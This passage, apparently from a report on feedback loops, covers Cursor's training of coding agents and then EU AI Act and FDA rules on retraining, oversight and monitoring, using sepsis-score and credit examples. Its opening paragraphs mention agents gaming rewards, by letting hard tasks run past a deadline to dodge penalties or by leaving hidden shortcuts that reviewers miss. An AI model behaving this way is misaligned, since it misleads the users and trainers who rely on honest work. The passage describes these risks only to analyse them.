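If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a new checkpoint every five, the company will have replaced the model once or twice by the time the user responds, so the response is no longer on-policy. Cursor could lengthen the cycle, which would also give reviewers more time, or it could train on older data and accept the problems that come with it. Using only the responses that arrive in time would repeat the mistake with the broken calls, because an agent could avoid a penalty by letting a hard task run past the deadline.

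There will also be fewer responses to learn from. Jackson and colleagues expect them to be clearer, since the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That seems right when the user is judging whether the program runs. But someone who receives several hours of work at once may read less of it, which would make hidden shortcuts more likely to survive.

It is also hard to tell from a single reward for a long session which step went wrong. In Cursor's example, an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and carries on with hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trained the model to produce similar probabilities at that step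 without the hint. This corrects a specific step in a long task, but only if someone has already identified the behaviour as a mistake.

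## Legal duties in the European Union and the United States

Cursor can decide what tests a new version of its coding agent must pass before release, but a bank or a hospital may not have that freedom. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on makers and users of "high-risk" systems, and several of these duties concern decision loops. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and can authorise a plan for retraining a device during the same review.

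### Which loops the AI Act covers

A system is high-risk if its use appears in the Act's Annex III, or if it is part of a product that falls under one of the laws in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. National Law Review mentions credit assessment and law enforcement among the Annex III uses, and medical devices among the products.

Many decision loops fall outside both lists. Annex III exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a system like Stripe's has no high-risk duties. It doesn't mention music recommenders or coding agents. Its law enforcement entries cover assessments of people, so a patrol map that scores only places seems to fall outside them too, even though patrol maps are a standard example of runaway feedback.

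Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess a person's risk of committing a crime. A reoffending score that also draws on other information may be legal, but it counts as high-risk. The ban doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime.

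For high-risk systems, the Act places some duty at each of the seven intervention points.

| Intervention point | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Decision | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it (Article 14) |
| Recording of the outcome | Build in automatic logs of the system's operation (Article 12), which need not include the true outcome |
| Admission of data | Examine the training data for harmful bias and correct it (Article 10) |
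| Training objective | Document what the system is designed to optimise (Annex IV) |
| Retraining schedule | Document any changes planned in advance (Annex IV) |
| Release | Assess the system before sale, and again after a substantial modification (Article 43) |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life (Article 72) |

### Systems that continue to learn

The Act's most direct rule on feedback is paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15*. It covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that possibly biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loop with suitable measures. The article doesn't specify the measures, so a developer could choose exploration, weighting or a holdout set.

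This wording fits some loops better than others. If a lender's model wrongly refuses a group of applicants, its biased output has clearly shaped the later data. But when a correct sepsis alert leads to successful treatment, the bias appears only after retraining. A regulator could reasonably treat the retrained model's low scores as the biased output, but a developer could argue that the original alerts were not biased and needed no correction.

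The Act also leaves unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it offline and releases it again, because it doesn't define the phrase. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes systems that continue to learn as adapting automatically, which suggests that a model fixed between yearly releases doesn't count. But offline retraining can cause the same feedback, as the readmission example showed. The narrower reading seems closer to the text, though a careful developer would prepare for the broader one.

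Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to the training data of any high-risk system that uses such data, however the system learns. Developers must check for bias likely to harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where outputs influence later inputs. A developer who retrains a system offline would therefore still have to examine how earlier decisions shaped the data.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and made this kind of examination easier. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems (broadly, their makers) could rely on the Act to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other systems. A bank could now check whether a purchased model's refusals had left one ethnic group almost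 absent from its repayment records. The new rule does not require such checks, and it allows them only if they are strictly necessary and other data would not suffice. The bank must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

### Changes planned in advance

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. A system retrained offline would probably be treated the same way under the general definition, provided the first assessment covered the retraining. The meaning of "continue to learn" therefore matters more for the duty to prevent feedback than for the duty to reassess.

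For most Annex III uses, including credit, providers assess their own systems. A company that sells a credit model would judge for itself whether a retrained version had stayed within its plan, although the authorities could investigate later. Many medical devices instead need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved.

A hospital that buys a model and substantially modifies it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then give the hospital technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. This could help the hospital deal with feedback, because it knows how it treated its patients but may not know how the original provider selected the training data.

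### Oversight on paper

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

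An organisation could appear to comply with these rules without getting much real oversight. It could appoint a loan officer, send her on a course about automation bias, and give her thirty seconds for each application. Awareness of the bias may not protect her judgement either, since Glickman and Sharot's participants misjudged how much an algorithm had influenced them. The Omnibus has also weakened the Act's general duty on staff knowledge of AI, so organisations must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

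The Act still includes the stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems, and the word "effectively" gives an authority grounds to ask for evidence. A bank could show how often its officers overruled wrong advice in exercises with known answers. But even good reviewers can't tell from individual applications who is missing from the training data.

Article 72 on monitoring is better suited to that problem. It requires providers to gather data on a system's performance, including data from the organisations that use it. But a credit provider that tracks only defaults on approved loans would still miss every wrongful refusal. To give providers more flexibility, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template, which could include a section for reporting how many outcomes are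 missing and why.

### When the duties begin

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product laws |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as credit |
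| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Credit providers will have only three months between the monitoring guidance and the start of their duties. The Commission must also write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the rules on training data, oversight and feedback, but the Omnibus sets no deadline for these. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported that the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft when the Omnibus appeared in July 2026. The missing standards matter because a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

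Systems already on the market stay exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, and the Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining is such a change. A company could first sell a credit model in November 2027 and then retrain it every year with the same features and method. It could argue that the design had never changed, even though the model had learned from more and more of its own decisions. A provider may also put off a useful redesign to keep the exemption.

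### Authorising future updates in the United States

A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission for a change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law exempts changes covered by a predetermined change control plan, which FDA authorises together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that plans for devices that use AI have three parts.

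1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the expected performance. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software makes them automatically, and whether every site gets the same version.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker has to fix the pass marks for the tests in advance.
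3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will limit the risks.

An update needs no new submission if the plan lists it and the maker follows the protocol. A typical example is retraining to improve accuracy with new data from the same patient population and the same type of input. A plan can't change the device's intended use. FDA will consider automatic updates, but suggests that makers limit the extent of those updates.

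FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and its summary of that version describes the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, but if a maker departs from an authorised plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can take legal action.

One device with such a plan is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software helps medical staff position an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. Its advice affects which pictures they record but doesn't change the heart, so retraining it should be easier than retraining a score that leads to treatment.

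Makers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device had an authorised plan for updates, the maker must compare the new device with the version before any updates under that plan. This prevents a series of small declines from lowering the standard unnoticed. But the comparison happens only when someone makes a new submission, and FDA doesn't intend to re-review updates that followed an authorised plan. A mistake in the protocol could therefore affect every update made under it.

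The FDA's general advice is that test data should be independent of the training data, represent the intended patients and usually come from different sites. Records from another hospital that uses the same sepsis score could meet all three conditions, but staff there will also have treated the patients it flagged, so the records would still include outcomes that the device has altered. The maker would have to address this in the protocol's methods for managing data and retraining.

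### A sepsis score retrained every year

Suppose a company sells a sepsis score and retrains it each year on records from the hospitals that use it. In one group of patients, 60 per cent would deteriorate without an alert. Staff treat everyone in the group after an alert, and 30 per cent deteriorate. The company builds two candidates for the next version, one trained on the recorded outcomes and one that corrects for the effect of treatment.

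The company's plan requires predictions to be within 5 percentage points of the rate observed in last year's patients.

| Candidate | Predicted risk | Observed rate | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on recorded outcomes | 30% | 30% | 0 points | Passes |
| Corrected for treatment | 60% | 30% | 30 points | Fails |

The test accepts the version that underestimates the danger there would be without an alert, and rejects the one that estimates it correctly. If FDA had authorised this plan, the company could release the accepted version without a new submission, but could not release the rejected one under the plan. It could keep the old version, since skipping a planned update isn't a deviation, but it would generally need FDA to authorise a revised plan before it could change the test.

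The company should therefore decide how to account for treatment before it submits the plan. The protocol could use treatment effects from randomised trials to estimate what would have happened without alerts, then compare predictions with that estimate. Withholding alerts from a holdout set would be hard to defend for sepsis. FDA could still reject the estimate if the trials involved very different patients, but the disagreement would come before the first update.

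In the European Union, the score would probably count as a high-risk medical device, with duties that apply from 2 August 2028. A notified body would assess it together with the company's planned changes. Yearly retraining within those plans should not count as a substantial modification under the AI Act, although the separate law on medical devices has its own rules on changes. Article 10 of the AI Act would also require the company to examine its training data, and the effect of treatment on those data would be an obvious thing to check. But if the notified body accepted the same 5-point test, the company could still release the same bad update.

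The grace period might delay all of this. If the company first sold the score in July 2028, it could claim that yearly retraining left the design unchanged. If the score was intended for public authorities, the company could use that argument only until August 2030.

### An aim without a test

Article 15(4) doesn't specify how much feedback is acceptable or how to measure it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15's rules on robustness. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, an article in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, calls the feedback rule Article 15's "most under-documented obligation".

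A single numerical test would probably make things worse, because a requirement based on AUC, for example, could favour a harmful medical model like the one in the radiotherapy example. The Act instead requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could differ between sectors. Until these exist, a regulator could ask every provider which records had been shaped by earlier decisions, which outcomes were missing, and what the provider had done about these problems. These questions don't require a numerical threshold, and a provider that couldn't answer them would have trouble showing that it had reduced feedback "as far as possible".

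### The burden on small developers

Detailed plans and assessments cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger companies, submit technical documentation on a simpler form. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies can also use a simplified quality management system. A company that makes five significant yearly updates under one FDA plan may avoid five further submissions, though it has to design and justify all the tests at the start.

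Simpler paperwork doesn't reduce the cost of measuring how a model has affected its own training data. When a randomly approved borrower defaults, a small lender loses as much as a large one would on a loan of the same size, and it needs a similar number of random approvals for an equally precise estimate. Small developers could share this cost by pooling records, but they would have to define outcomes in the same way and record which decisions a model had influenced.
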